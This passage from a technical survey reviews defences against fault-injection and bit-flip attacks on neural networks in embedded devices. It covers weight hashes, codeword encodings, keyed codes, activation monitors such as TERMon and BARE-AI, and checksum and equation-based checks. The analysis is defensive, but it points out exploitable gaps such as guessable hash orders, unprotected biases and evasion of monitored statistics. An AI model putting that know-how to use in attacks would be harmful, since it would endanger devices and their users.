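The 1-in-256 figure also depends on secrecy. The device reads the weights in a secret order so that an attacker can't compute a second weight change that restores the hash. An attacker who knew both the order and the table could do so, which would raise the chance of a miss from 0.4% to nearly 100%. The order may not be hard to guess, because the paper's example reads a layer's four-dimensional block of weights one dimension at a time, and four dimensions can be ordered in only 24 ways. Even without the secrets, an attacker who keeps trying different multi-weight changes can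 expect one to pass after about 256 attempts. A longer hash would fix this with little overhead.

More recently, Abumandour and colleagues argue that several of these methods protect the wrong parameters. RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights, HASHTAG protects the layers that a gradient search would pick, and one error-correction scheme protects everything except the 32-bit biases. Their attack targets those biases, but they did not test it against these three defences, so the gap is inferred from the defences' designs. Extending the checks to cover the biases should add little overhead, because biases take up little memory.

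### Weights stored as codewords

DeepNcode changes how the device stores each weight instead of storing a separate signature. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, and DeepNcode represents each by a 7-bit pattern from a Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code. The other 112 patterns are invalid, so finding one of them reveals a fault. Any two valid patterns differ in at least three bits, so one or two bit flips in a stored weight always produce an invalid pattern.

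Velčický and colleagues assigned the patterns so that the changes attackers favour require the most bit flips. In ordinary notation, flipping the top bit turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). In the 7-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, so the same change takes seven flips.

The paper reports that the gradient search needs an average of 223 flips instead of 19 to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-20 that uses a 12-bit code. The figure of 223 comes from taking the weight changes in attacks on unprotected networks and counting how many flips the same changes would need in the new code, not from attacking a protected network. A real attacker would look for changes that need fewer flips. In the 7-bit code, three flips can change 5 to −8 (1111111), which is a larger error than changing it to −3. The improvement for 4-bit weights could therefore be closer to threefold than to the reported sevenfold.

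Some physical faults would also produce valid patterns. All zeros and all ones are valid in the 7-bit code, where they represent 0 and −8. Breier and colleagues' pulses often filled whole bytes with ones.

The code needs 75% to 125% more memory for 4-bit weights and 50% to 75% more for 8-bit weights. Decoding a 4-bit ResNet-20 before every inference would add about 37% to the run time on a desktop processor. All of this assumes that the attacker does not tamper with the decoding program.

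### Keyed codes

A message authentication code is a short tag that the device computes from the data and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot predict how a change will affect the tag or compute a valid tag for altered weights.

In a toy version, the device multiplies the four weights by secret numbers, say 83, 140, 29 and 201, adds the products and keeps the remainder after division by 257. The original weights give 92. Flipping the top bits of 12 and −7, which left the plain sum at 40, gives 192. The flips would cancel only if the two secret multipliers were equal, and the attacker doesn't know them. Real codes are built more carefully and use much longer tags. With a 128-bit tag, a change made without knowing the secret goes undetected with a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so measuring a detection rate would add little.

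If the reference is stored where the attacker can't write, an ordinary cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is as good as a keyed one. The key is essential when the tag is stored in the same memory as the weights. The tag should then also cover the block's address and the model version, or an attacker could replace a block with an older one and its valid tag.

Li and colleagues rejected standard codes such as MD5 and CRC because of their overhead when checking millions of weights at every inference. The clothing classifier that Gaine and colleagues attacked is small enough that a device could process all its parameters in 3.5 milliseconds, at an assumed 20 MB per second. For networks of this size, there seems little reason to use a two-bit signature or leave some layers unchecked.

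| Method | Extra storage | Detects with certainty | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 1 bit per byte | Any single flip in a byte | Two flips in a byte |
| Error-correcting memory | 8 bits per 64 | Up to two flips per word | Some groups of three or more flips |
| RADAR | 2 bits per group | One top-bit flip per group | Cancelling pairs; many lower-bit flips |
| HASHTAG | 257 bytes per checked layer | One changed weight in a checked layer | Anything in other layers; 1 in 256 larger changes |
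| DeepNcode | 50% to 125% of the model | One or two flips per weight | Changes from one valid pattern to another |
| Keyed code, 128 bits | 16 bytes per block or model | Nothing, strictly speaking | About 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ blind changes |

### Flips in the program

All of these methods can report that the weights are intact while the program that uses them is corrupt. Deep-learning compilers turn a network into machine code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack on that code that needs an average of 1.4 bit flips, and reports 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights. The attack on the code leaves the weights unchanged, so no check of the weights can detect it.

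Few bits in a program lower a neural network's accuracy when flipped. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library, one at a time, and ran an image classifier after each change. Only 85 reversals lowered the accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. Random damage to the program would usually have no effect, but an attacker needs to find just one of the 85.

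The researchers who attacked compiled networks have also proposed a defence called BitShield. It monitors gradients while the network runs, stops if they leave a predefined range, and uses checksums to protect the monitoring code itself. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, BitShield stopped 97.9% of attacks on a compiled ResNet-50 and added 8.2% to the run time. Yan and colleagues consider it ineffective for quantised networks because their gradients can't be computed. This would rule it out for most microcontrollers.

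ObfusBFA inserts dummy neurons and layers, and instructions that do nothing, so that the vulnerable bits are no longer where the attacker expects them. It does not check for changes. The device can repeat this process with a new random layout, for example every ten minutes. In the tests, attacks on compiled networks and on the library no longer reduced accuracy. For attacks on weights, the bit-flip search reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 from 85% to 11% without ObfusBFA, and to 83% with it. When the attacker also flipped the bits around each target in the code, the program crashed or timed out more often but did not become less accurate.

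A device with ObfusBFA alone would survive many attacks without detecting them. Yan and colleagues tested it on a server, but a microcontroller that runs its program directly from flash would have to rewrite the flash for each new layout. Abumandour and colleagues add that the method relies on random bit flips being harmless, which is not true of flips in 32-bit biases.

For a microcontroller, the more obvious remedy is to extend the hash or keyed code to the program, which, like the weights, is a fixed sequence of bytes with a known reference. The check can also cover scaling factors and other settings if the device can read them back, which the host of the Neural Compute Stick could not do.

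### The time between checks

A check shows only what the memory contained when the device read it. At 20 MB per second, hashing a 1 MB model takes 50 milliseconds. If one inference takes 10 milliseconds, the network can produce five answers with bad weights while the device computes one hash.

The delay is longer if a fault hits the first weights just after the check has read them. The current pass then ends without an alarm, and the next one finds the error about 100 milliseconds after the fault. A device that starts one pass per minute may use bad weights for just over a minute, and one that checks only at start-up may use them until the next restart.

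Velčický and colleagues base their decoding interval on the speed of Rowhammer. They calculate that an attacker would need at least 11 seconds to flip enough bits in a protected 4-bit network, and conclude that decoding once every 1,000 inferences is sufficient. But at the flipping speed they quote, 0.31 bits per second, the attack would take nearly two minutes. Neither figure applies to an electromagnetic pulse, which changes millions of bits at once.

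RADAR avoids the gap by checking the weights as they arrive from DRAM, but it must do so for every inference. Another option is to run a complete check after each inference and withhold the answer until the check passes. That would add 50 milliseconds in this example, which would probably be acceptable for a door lock but might not be for a drone.

A delayed check can detect only faults that are still in memory when it runs. It cannot detect weights altered on their way out of flash, wrong activations, skipped instructions or faulty comparisons of the final scores. Even RADAR's check on arrival would not detect a weight that changes afterwards in a register. To detect such faults, a device has to check the values that the network computes.

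## Do a network's internal activations reveal a fault?

Activations change with every input, so a monitor can't compare them with a fixed reference value, as it can with weights. It can only test whether a layer's activations look like those of a working network. However, this test may detect faults that never reach memory.

### From clean runs to an alarm

Most methods follow the same four steps:

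1. Before deployment, the developer runs the intact network on thousands of ordinary inputs.
2. For each monitored layer, the developer computes a few statistics of the activations and stores their usual values and spread.
3. In use, the device computes the same statistics for each new input and measures how far they are from the stored values.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the device raises an alarm.

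One common statistic is sparsity, the share of activations that are zero:

S = (number of zeros) / (number of activations).

Entropy describes how evenly the activations spread over their range. The device sorts them into bins and computes

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of activations in bin k. Entropy is zero when all activations fall into one bin and highest when every bin holds the same share.

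Kurtosis shows how strongly a few extreme values dominate the spread:

K = (average of (a − μ)⁴) / σ⁴,

where a is an activation, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

The table applies these formulas to a toy layer with eight activations. The entropy bins are 0, 1, 2, and "3 or more".

| Case | Activations | Sparsity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
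| Normal | 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.8 |
| One value far too large | 0, 2, 0, 100, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 6.1 |
| Three values forced to zero | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 6.1 |
| Right values, wrong places | 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.8 |

Only kurtosis reacts to the single large value, which is why monitors combine several statistics. None of the three reacts in the last case, because they don't depend on where each value is. The statistics would probably also have looked normal after the shortened loop in Gaine and colleagues' attack, because the values left over from the previous image were genuine activations.

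Real layers also have many more activations, so a small fault has less effect on sparsity. In a layer with 10,000 activations, forcing one to zero changes the sparsity by 0.01 percentage points.

The Mahalanobis distance combines several statistics into one number. If f is the list of current values, m is the list of clean averages and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each statistic varies and which ones vary together, the distance is

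d = √((f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m)).

For a single statistic, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose two statistics normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, d is about 2.1. If one is two above its mean and the other is two below, d is about 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs in clean runs.

### How many false alarms a threshold causes

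Detectors commonly raise an alarm when a reading is more than two standard deviations above its mean. If clean readings follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of them exceed that limit. If a detector checks one statistic in each of ten layers and the statistics are independent, the chance that all ten stay below the limit is 0.977¹⁰, or 79%, so about 21% of clean runs would raise a false alarm.

Each layer feeds the next, so the layers are not independent and the true false-alarm rate is probably lower. Monitoring more statistics per layer, or adding a lower limit to the upper one, raises the rate again. To keep the total at 1% with ten independent limits, each limit has to sit at about 3.1 standard deviations, where only 0.1% of clean readings exceed it. The monitor then misses any fault that causes a smaller shift.

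*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) builds this trade-off into the design of a monitor that runs on an FPGA. The monitor tracks eight values per inference: the mean and standard deviation of the input, the mean and sparsity of the first layer's activations, the largest activation in a later layer, and three measures of how confident the output is. For a total false-alarm budget of 1%, each value gets one eighth, split evenly between its lower and upper limits, so each limit excludes 0.0625% of clean runs, or one in 1,600.

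The limits come directly from the clean data, so they don't depend on the data following a bell curve, but setting them takes a lot of data. TERMon also keeps separate limits for each class the network can report. For a thousand-class network, a developer would need at least 1.6 million clean runs to expect one run beyond each limit.

TERMon also combines alarms from successive inferences. Corrupted weights persist from one inference to the next, so the monitor has repeated chances to detect them. If 1% of clean runs raise a false alarm and these alarms are independent, three in a row will occur by chance once in a million times. Successive camera frames are not independent, so the real rate would be higher.

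In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, TERMon reliably detected weight faults that reduced accuracy when it could observe several inferences. Harmless faults raised alarms about as often as clean runs did. Sateesan and Dushku consider this an advantage for devices such as satellites, where reloading the model after every harmless fault would use too many resources.

The monitor has only one chance to detect a transient fault. TERMon's threat model excludes faults in activations, registers, arithmetic and control flow, which are most of the faults that a memory check can't find. The tests also used only floating-point weights, so they provide little evidence about 8-bit integer networks.

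### BARE-AI's counters and classifier

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to detect a fault, find the damaged layer and repair it. The system is designed for an accelerator that stores its weights in off-chip memory, and its threat model excludes attackers who can probe or modify the chip itself.

Hardware counters inside the accelerator collect statistics on each layer's activations during inference, including sparsity, entropy, kurtosis, mean, variance, sum of squares, and cosine drift. Cosine drift measures how far the activation pattern has turned from a stored clean pattern.

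The PULSE classifier uses these statistics to label each run as clean or attacked. The researchers trained it on recordings from both intact and deliberately damaged networks, so it may detect new kinds of attack less reliably than those it was trained on. In one test the difference was small. After training on attacks found by gradient search, PULSE reached 95.5% accuracy on the same kind of attack and 93.8% on random flips.

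After an alarm, BARE-AI computes an Activation Shift Index for each layer. This is the average relative change of the layer's k statistics:

ASI = (1/k) Σ |(v_now − v_clean) / (v_clean + δ)|,

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If sparsity falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and entropy rises from 1.75 to 1.82, the relative changes are 20% and 4%, and the index is 0.12. BARE-AI subtracts the layer's usual index and flags the layer if the remainder is more than two standard deviations above average. A statistic whose clean value is close to zero could dominate the index, because even a tiny change would then be large in relative terms.

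To repair a flagged layer, BARE-AI measures how many standard deviations each weight lies from the layer's clean mean. It replaces any weight beyond a set limit with that mean. The repair needs only two stored numbers per layer instead of a clean copy of the weights.

### How well BARE-AI detected bit flips

The researchers simulated bit flips in the weights of image classifiers and language models. For 32-bit floating-point weights, the results depended on the part of the number that the flip hit:

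| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction (mantissa) | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

This order matches the size of the errors, so missing a flip in the fraction bits may matter little. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a bit-flip detector for language models and reports that the flips the detector missed were mostly in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text.

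A clean run contains no flipped bit, so one detector with one threshold should have one false positive rate. PULSE's three different rates suggest that the researchers trained or adjusted it separately for each group. The operator of a deployed device couldn't do that without knowing in advance which bit an attacker will choose.

In another test, the researchers flipped random bits in ResNet-18 and in ViT-B, a vision transformer that classifies images. Detection accuracy was 91.3% for a single flip, with 4.2% false alarms, and 97.4% for eight flips. The single-flip result does not fit the table above. If the weights were 32-bit, 23 of every 32 bits were fraction bits, and the rates in the table would give an overall accuracy of only 77% to 81%. A fraction flip also changes a weight by at most half its value, and ResNet-18 has over 11 million weights, so it would be surprising if one such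 flip measurably changed the statistics of a whole layer. Oddly, accuracy for 1,000 random flips in ResNet-18 was 93.2%, lower than for eight.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew which statistics BARE-AI monitors and chose bits and inputs to keep them close to normal. PULSE still reached at least 93.8% accuracy and missed no more than 5.8% of these attacks. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 97.2% for an attack that spread six flips over several layers without trying to evade detection. The small drop is encouraging, but its size depends on how good the simulated attacker was. The reported results also don't show how much damage the evasive flips still did.

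Detection accuracy on language models ranged from 74% for BERT-Large to 95% for one test of Qwen3-0.6B. The results most relevant to embedded devices are for 8-bit image classifiers, on which PULSE detected targeted attacks with 95.4% to 96.9% accuracy, slightly below its results for the 32-bit versions.

### Accuracy and cost come from different detectors

All these accuracy figures come from software running on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor. In that software, PULSE combines the votes of three models. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, are collections of decision trees. The third is an LSTM, a neural network with memory, which tracks how the statistics change from layer to layer.

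The hardware overhead figures are for a much smaller detector, a network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons trained to imitate the three models. With 20 inputs, it would have about 500 parameters. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge this difference but do not report how accurately the small network detects attacks. Their headline figures, up to 98% detection and less than 3% more energy, therefore come from two different detectors, and nobody has shown that one detector can achieve both.

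The researchers estimated the monitor's overhead by designing its circuit for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Across four image classifiers, the monitor increased energy use by about 2.5%, chip area by less than 4% and inference time by 9% to 12%. With only 20 counters, the delay fell to 6.3% and detection accuracy was 93.6%. The baseline for these percentages is partly an estimate too, because the researchers scaled it from measurements of Eyeriss, an older accelerator.

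A manufacturer that buys finished microcontrollers can't add such a circuit and would have to compute the statistics in software. Simple statistics should add little computation. In a layer whose filters have 3 × 3 × 32 weights, computing each activation takes 288 multiply-and-add steps, and checking whether the result is zero takes one comparison.

A more serious doubt is that PULSE may have used information that wouldn't be available on a device in use. Loss and mean squared error are near the top of the random forest's ranking of useful features. Computing the loss normally requires the correct label, which the device doesn't have, and neither feature is among the listed statistics that the hardware counters collect. If these features contributed to the reported accuracy, a real device would probably do worse. It could compute the loss for a reference input, a stored input with a known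 answer, but that wouldn't check the inferences in between.

Cosine drift has a similar problem because its formula needs a stored value for every activation in the clean pattern. The first layer of ResNet-18 produces about 800,000 activations for a standard image, but the paper puts the monitor's entire memory at a few kilobytes. A compressed pattern might fit but could be less sensitive.

Counters of this kind can also miss other forms of tampering. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which shares two authors with *BARE-AI*, reports that a classifier using similar counters did no better than chance at detecting a malicious module hidden in the machine-learning infrastructure.

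### Repairing weights without a clean copy

BARE-AI's repair restored most of the lost accuracy in some image classifiers and little in language models:

| Network | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | After attack | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| ViT-B | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 100 sign bits | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% |
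| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |

The method is less effective against the attack on sign bits, which reverses the signs of the network's largest weights, for example turning 0.8 into −0.8. A layer's mean weight is usually close to zero, so both values are about equally far from it. The repair therefore either leaves the damaged weight in place or also deletes intact weights of the same size.

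Elsewhere, the paper lists a "recovery accuracy" of 94.1% for what appears to be the same attacked ResNet-18. That is higher than the network's accuracy before the attack, so the table's 46.9% is safer to rely on. The figures for ViT-B conflict in the same way (93.8% and 41.8%).

A clean copy of the weights allows repair without guesswork. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates damaged parts of language models, reports that replacing those parts from a clean model restored accuracy completely. A device that runs its network from RAM and still has an undamaged copy in flash should simply reload that copy.

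### Why unusual inputs can look like faults

Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of harmless changes in the inputs to future work. Such changes could be a major source of false alarms in a real product, because dusk, fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar object also changes the activations, and the clean profile covers only the conditions that the developer recorded.

In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) flipped single bits in the weights and activations of three object detectors and two image classifiers. Separately, they added noise or blur to the input images or lowered their contrast. Typically, a harmful bit flip made a few activations much too large, while a degraded image shifted many activations by a small amount.

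The detector adds up the activations in each feature map, which is the output of one filter. It sorts a layer's sums and records the smallest, the largest and nine values at evenly spaced ranks in between. A bit flip mainly changes the largest sum, while a degraded image slightly changes many of the recorded values. A decision tree compares these values with their ranges in clean runs and labels the run as normal, a memory fault or a type of input fault.

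For every network, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faults detected) averaged at least 93% across the fault types. For most of the networks, two points from different layers were nearly as good as the full set. One of the layers usually had to be near the end, because the detector can't catch a fault that occurs after the last layer it monitors. With so few points, the fault detector added 0.3% to 1.6% to the run time of the object detectors, but 54% to that of AlexNet, a much smaller network.

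The most common error was to report noise where there was none. For ResNet-50, about a quarter of the noise alarms were wrong.

Bit flips would probably be harder to distinguish from degraded images on a microcontroller. The tested networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the researchers concentrated many of the flips on the three highest exponent bits because random flips rarely changed the answer. An 8-bit activation, by contrast, can't exceed 127, however large the error behind it. If a fault pushes a neuron's total below zero, ReLU outputs an ordinary zero.

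In contrast to these results, TERMon could hardly distinguish unusual or manipulated images from normal ones. This is partly because Geissler and colleagues trained their detector on examples of degraded images, while TERMon used only clean runs and strict limits that allowed 1% false alarms. For a monitor meant only to find hardware faults, ignoring unusual images is an advantage. If the developer allows more false alarms in order to detect smaller faults, more unusual images will raise alarms too.

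### EFFECT did not test bit faults

*EFFECT* (Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for comparing activation monitors. The tool records the outputs of selected layers and gives the same recordings to each detector, so the network needs no retraining. In a product, the chosen detector would run in parallel with inference.

The researchers monitored one early and one late layer in two compact image classifiers, MobileNet and ShuffleNetV2. They combined seven detection methods with five ways of reducing the recorded data to a common size. Normal cases came from 10,000 photographs that the networks classified correctly. The abnormal cases were of three kinds:

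- photographs of objects outside the known classes;
- unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, which stood in for adversarial attacks;
- 10,000 images of white noise, which stood in for hardware faults.

The experiments therefore included no bit flips. White noise is a poor substitute for them, since Geissler and colleagues found that noise and memory faults shift activations differently. White noise was also the category the detectors confused least with the others, so including it probably made the overall results look better.

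For ShuffleNetV2, the best detector took the largest activation in each feature map and computed the Mahalanobis distance. It distinguished normal from abnormal cases with 93% accuracy and identified the kind of case with 86% accuracy. For MobileNet, the same method reached only 80% and 58%, and a small neural network did better, with 90% and 84%.

The memory figures are more useful for embedded devices. The covariance matrices grow with the square of the number of feature maps. For the 1,048 maps recorded from ShuffleNetV2, the Mahalanobis method had to store about two million numbers, or 8 MB, which is far more memory than a typical microcontroller has. For MobileNet's 96 maps, it had to store 36,000 numbers, or 144 KB. Comparing each run with the class averages by ordinary distance required storing only 192 numbers for MobileNet and was 76% accurate.

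### Telling faults from manipulated inputs

If a monitor reports only "abnormal", the operator still has to find out whether the hardware or the input caused the problem. *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier trained to distinguish these causes. In split computing, a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting feature maps to a server, which runs the rest. The classifier runs on the server, so someone who holds the device can't tamper with it directly.

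The team from the Politecnico di Torino used a ResNet-50 and 2,500 photographs. They created the faulty cases by simulating errors in a graphics processor's matrix multiplications. Each fault corrupted 0.4% to 10% of a layer's output, in the 13 highest bits of 32-bit numbers. They created the adversarial cases by changing the input images slightly until the network gave a different answer. The classifier, a small neural network, then labelled each set of feature maps as clean, faulty or adversarial.

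The version that the researchers recommend compresses the feature maps to three channels. It produced these results on the test set:

| Actual case | Labelled clean | Labelled faulty | Labelled adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 95.6% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Faulty | 1.3% | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 2.0% | 0.03% | 98.0% |

The paper reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.84% for this version. The classifier adds 31% to the number of operations. On the same data, a method based on simple statistics added less than 0.1% but scored only 66.7%. A detector that always raises an alarm would get the same score if half the cases were faulty, so this method may not distinguish faulty cases from normal ones. A method based on Mahalanobis distance scored 84.6% and added 178%.

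The classifier labelled no clean case "faulty" in any of the six versions tested, but this may be partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. The values in the three-channel faulty maps had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.70 in the clean ones, although errors in high bits should increase the spread. According to the paper, the researchers preprocessed the three sets of data separately, and this included rescaling. If they rescaled the faulty maps by those maps' own much larger spread, the classifier could have recognised them by scale alone. A server in use could not rescale faulty maps separately, because it could not tell in advance which maps were faulty.

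The simulated faults were also large. Even the smallest fault corrupted one value in 250, whereas a laser that makes the processor skip one instruction may change a single activation.

Esposito and colleagues recommend a hardware self-test or maintenance after a "faulty" label and security measures after an "adversarial" one. This works if hardware faults are accidental. But deliberately injected faults would also be labelled "faulty", and the operator would send the device for repair instead of looking for an attacker.

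## Can the computation and its outputs be checked as they are produced?

Some checks test a property that must hold for every input, such as an equation relating a layer's inputs to its outputs. Others compare a result with a second copy of it. Unlike activation monitors, neither kind needs a learned description of normal behaviour.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. For example, a layer with two neurons, weights W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and inputs x = [5, 6] has the outputs 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39, which add up to 56. The device can also calculate this total without using the outputs. The columns of W add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the inputs gives 4×5 + 6×6 = 56. If a fault changes the second output from 39 to 47, the outputs add up to 64, which doesn't match the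 56 calculated from the column sums.

Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) dates it to 1984.

The developer has to compute the column sums before deployment. If a flip of the top bit turns the weight 4 into −124, the outputs become 17 and −729, which add up to −712. The stored column sums still give 56, so the check fails. A device that computed the column sums from the damaged weights would get 4 and −122, which give 4×5 − 122×6 = −712, so the check would pass.

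With stored sums, the check can detect a weight that changed in memory, a weight that a laser altered on its way from flash, and a wrong multiplication or addition. A check of the stored weights detects only the first. The sum check misses an input corrupted before the layer starts, because both totals change by the same amount. If the 6 becomes 70, both totals are 440 and the check passes.

Two errors can also cancel. If the outputs change from 17 and 39 to 25 and 31, they still add up to 56. A second checksum, which multiplies each output by its position before adding, can catch this. The correct result is 1×17 + 2×39 = 95, and the wrong outputs give 87. The two checksums can also repair a single error. When 39 becomes 47, the first total is 8 too high and the second is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second output, and subtracting 8 corrects it. *FT-CNN* (2020)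 uses such plain and position-weighted sums for convolutional layers.

Checksums work for convolutions because convolutions only multiply and add. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) notes that they don't work for non-linear operations such as ReLU. In an 8-bit network, the device also has to compare the totals before it shifts and clips them to 8 bits, because clipping changes the sum. The paper adds that checksums can overflow at low precision. A column of 200 8-bit weights can add up to 25,400, so its sum needs 16 bits. Adding the stored sum of the biases to the expected total extends the check to the 32-bit biases that Abumandour and colleagues attacked.

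A layer with m neurons and n inputs needs m × n multiplications, and the check adds n more. This increases the number of multiplications by 0.5% for a layer of 200 neurons, but by 10% for a typical last layer of ten. Most published measurements come from machines larger than embedded devices. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports an average overhead of 10.5% for checksums in a transformer's attention layers.

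*ReaLM* (2025) argues that exact checksums ignore a network's tolerance of small errors. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) reports that a variant called ApproxABFT, which accepts small differences, has 43.39% less overhead than the traditional method. Accepting small differences makes sense for random errors, but it also lets an attacker make small changes undetected. Integer arithmetic has no rounding errors, so an 8-bit network can use exact checksums without false alarms.

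### Equations for activation functions

*MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) checks some of the non-linear steps that checksums leave out. It is designed against the laser attack described in *DeepLaser*, in which the processor skips instructions inside an activation function.

The sigmoid function turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) can be rearranged as y / (1 − y) = eˣ, so the device can check y by computing eˣ separately and comparing the two sides. For x = 1, y is 0.731, and both sides equal 2.718. In the laser attack, the processor skips the minus sign in the exponent, so y becomes 0.269. The left side is then 0.368 instead of 2.718, which reveals the fault.

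The device approximates the exponential by adding up a series,

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …,

and the series for e⁻ˣ has the same terms with alternating signs. It can therefore reuse the terms it has already computed. For tanh, a similar function with values between −1 and 1, the published test looks more complicated but simplifies to checking that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the equations in simulation with 64-bit floating-point numbers and inputs from −3 to 3. They corrupted terms of the series in 1,000 runs per case:

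| Simulated fault | Detected in sigmoid | Detected in tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bit flipped in one term | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| One term skipped | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| One term replaced by a random number | 92.0% | 94.6% |
| Six terms skipped | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Many of the missed faults were probably harmless, because later terms are tiny. For x = 1, more than a third of the sigmoid's 30 terms are so small that skipping one should change the result by less than the detection threshold. The detection rates are surprisingly high given this, and would be easier to explain if they left out faults with no effect.

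To check ReLU, the device runs the function on both x and −x and adds the results. Unless x is zero, one result should be positive, so a sum of zero indicates a fault. For example, if a fault forces the output for x = 5 to zero, the sum is 0 + 0 and the check detects it. The check would also detect the fault Gaine and colleagues used to let negative values through, because for x = −5 the sum would be −5 + 5 = 0. But if a fault changes the output for x = 5 to 100, the sum is 100 and the check passes. Requiring the sum to equal |x| would detect this fault too.

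The paper's headline overhead is less than 1% for sigmoid and tanh on a microcontroller. The baseline was very slow, with the unprotected sigmoid test taking 0.62 seconds on a 16 MHz chip, so the same check would add a larger percentage to a faster sigmoid. For ReLU, which is far more common in small image networks, the overhead is 100%. On an FPGA, the protected sigmoid needs nine clock cycles instead of seven, which is 29% more, although the paper elsewhere gives "approximately 20%" and a doubling. In a complete TensorFlow model, inference took 56% longer with a protected sigmoid, 52% longer with protected tanh and 11% longer with protected ReLU.

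Softmax needs other checks, and Hommes and colleagues describe two. The first checks that the outputs add up to about 1, and the second checks that the loop ran the expected number of times. The second is the better defence against the clock glitches that cut the loop short, because the sum is still correct if the first class gets a score of 1 and all others get 0.

Malik and colleagues showed that one glitch can disturb the choice of the highest score even when every score is correct. *Shuffled-ArgMax* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lightweight countermeasure for this step on edge devices. A simple check is to go through the scores again and confirm that none is higher than the winner's, which takes only ten comparisons for ten classes.

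### Repeating a step with random numbers

Hommes and colleagues also attacked the copying of the input image, which happens before all of these checks. They fired an electromagnetic pulse during the copy and changed one pixel, which triggered the hidden backdoor. About 34% of the pulses worked. A checksum in the first layer would not have detected the change, because the image was already altered when the network received it.

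One countermeasure loads each byte twice, adds a different random number to each copy, subtracts it and compares the results. It then stores the byte, reads it back and compares again. In a test of 500 pulses fired at the protected copying routine, the check raised an alarm in 21.4% of cases, and no changed pixel went undetected. The check would miss two faults that gave both copies the same wrong value.

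Copying is the simplest use of a method that Erata, Chiu and colleagues proposed against both fault injection and attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use. The device replaces one computation with several on random-looking inputs and combines their results. For the matrix above, it can pick random numbers r = [2, −1] and use

Wx = W(x + r) − Wr.

The first product is [17, 41], the second is [0, 2], and the difference is the correct [17, 39]. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers must give the same answer. An attacker would need to cause errors that still agree after the random numbers cancel out, which is much harder than repeating the same fault twice. But running the calculation twice takes four multiplications instead of one, and the check misses damaged weights because they give the same wrong answer each time.

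Several of the same researchers wrote *Fault Injection Attacks and Countermeasures on TinyML Algorithms* (TinyML means machine learning on microcontrollers). HOST, a hardware-security conference, includes the paper in its *Accepted Papers (Preliminary List)* for 2026. Hommes and colleagues summarise what is probably this work, including versions of the method for sigmoid, matrix multiplication and convolution, but they give no detection rates.

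### Reference inputs

A device can test the whole network at once by running a reference input. In *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021) compare all 1,000 class scores, not just the winning class, with stored values, so a fault can raise an alarm even if the reference image still gets the right label. The stored scores take about 4 KB.

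The same paper presents a second detector that works on ordinary inputs. Like the sparsity monitors described earlier, it tracks the share of positive activations in each layer.

The researchers used software to change random weights and biases in three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used 1,000 images for each test. The last column is calculated from their results and covers only faults that changed the network's answer.

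| Network | Faults injected | Detected by reference image | Detected by activation rates | Harmful faults detected by activation rates |
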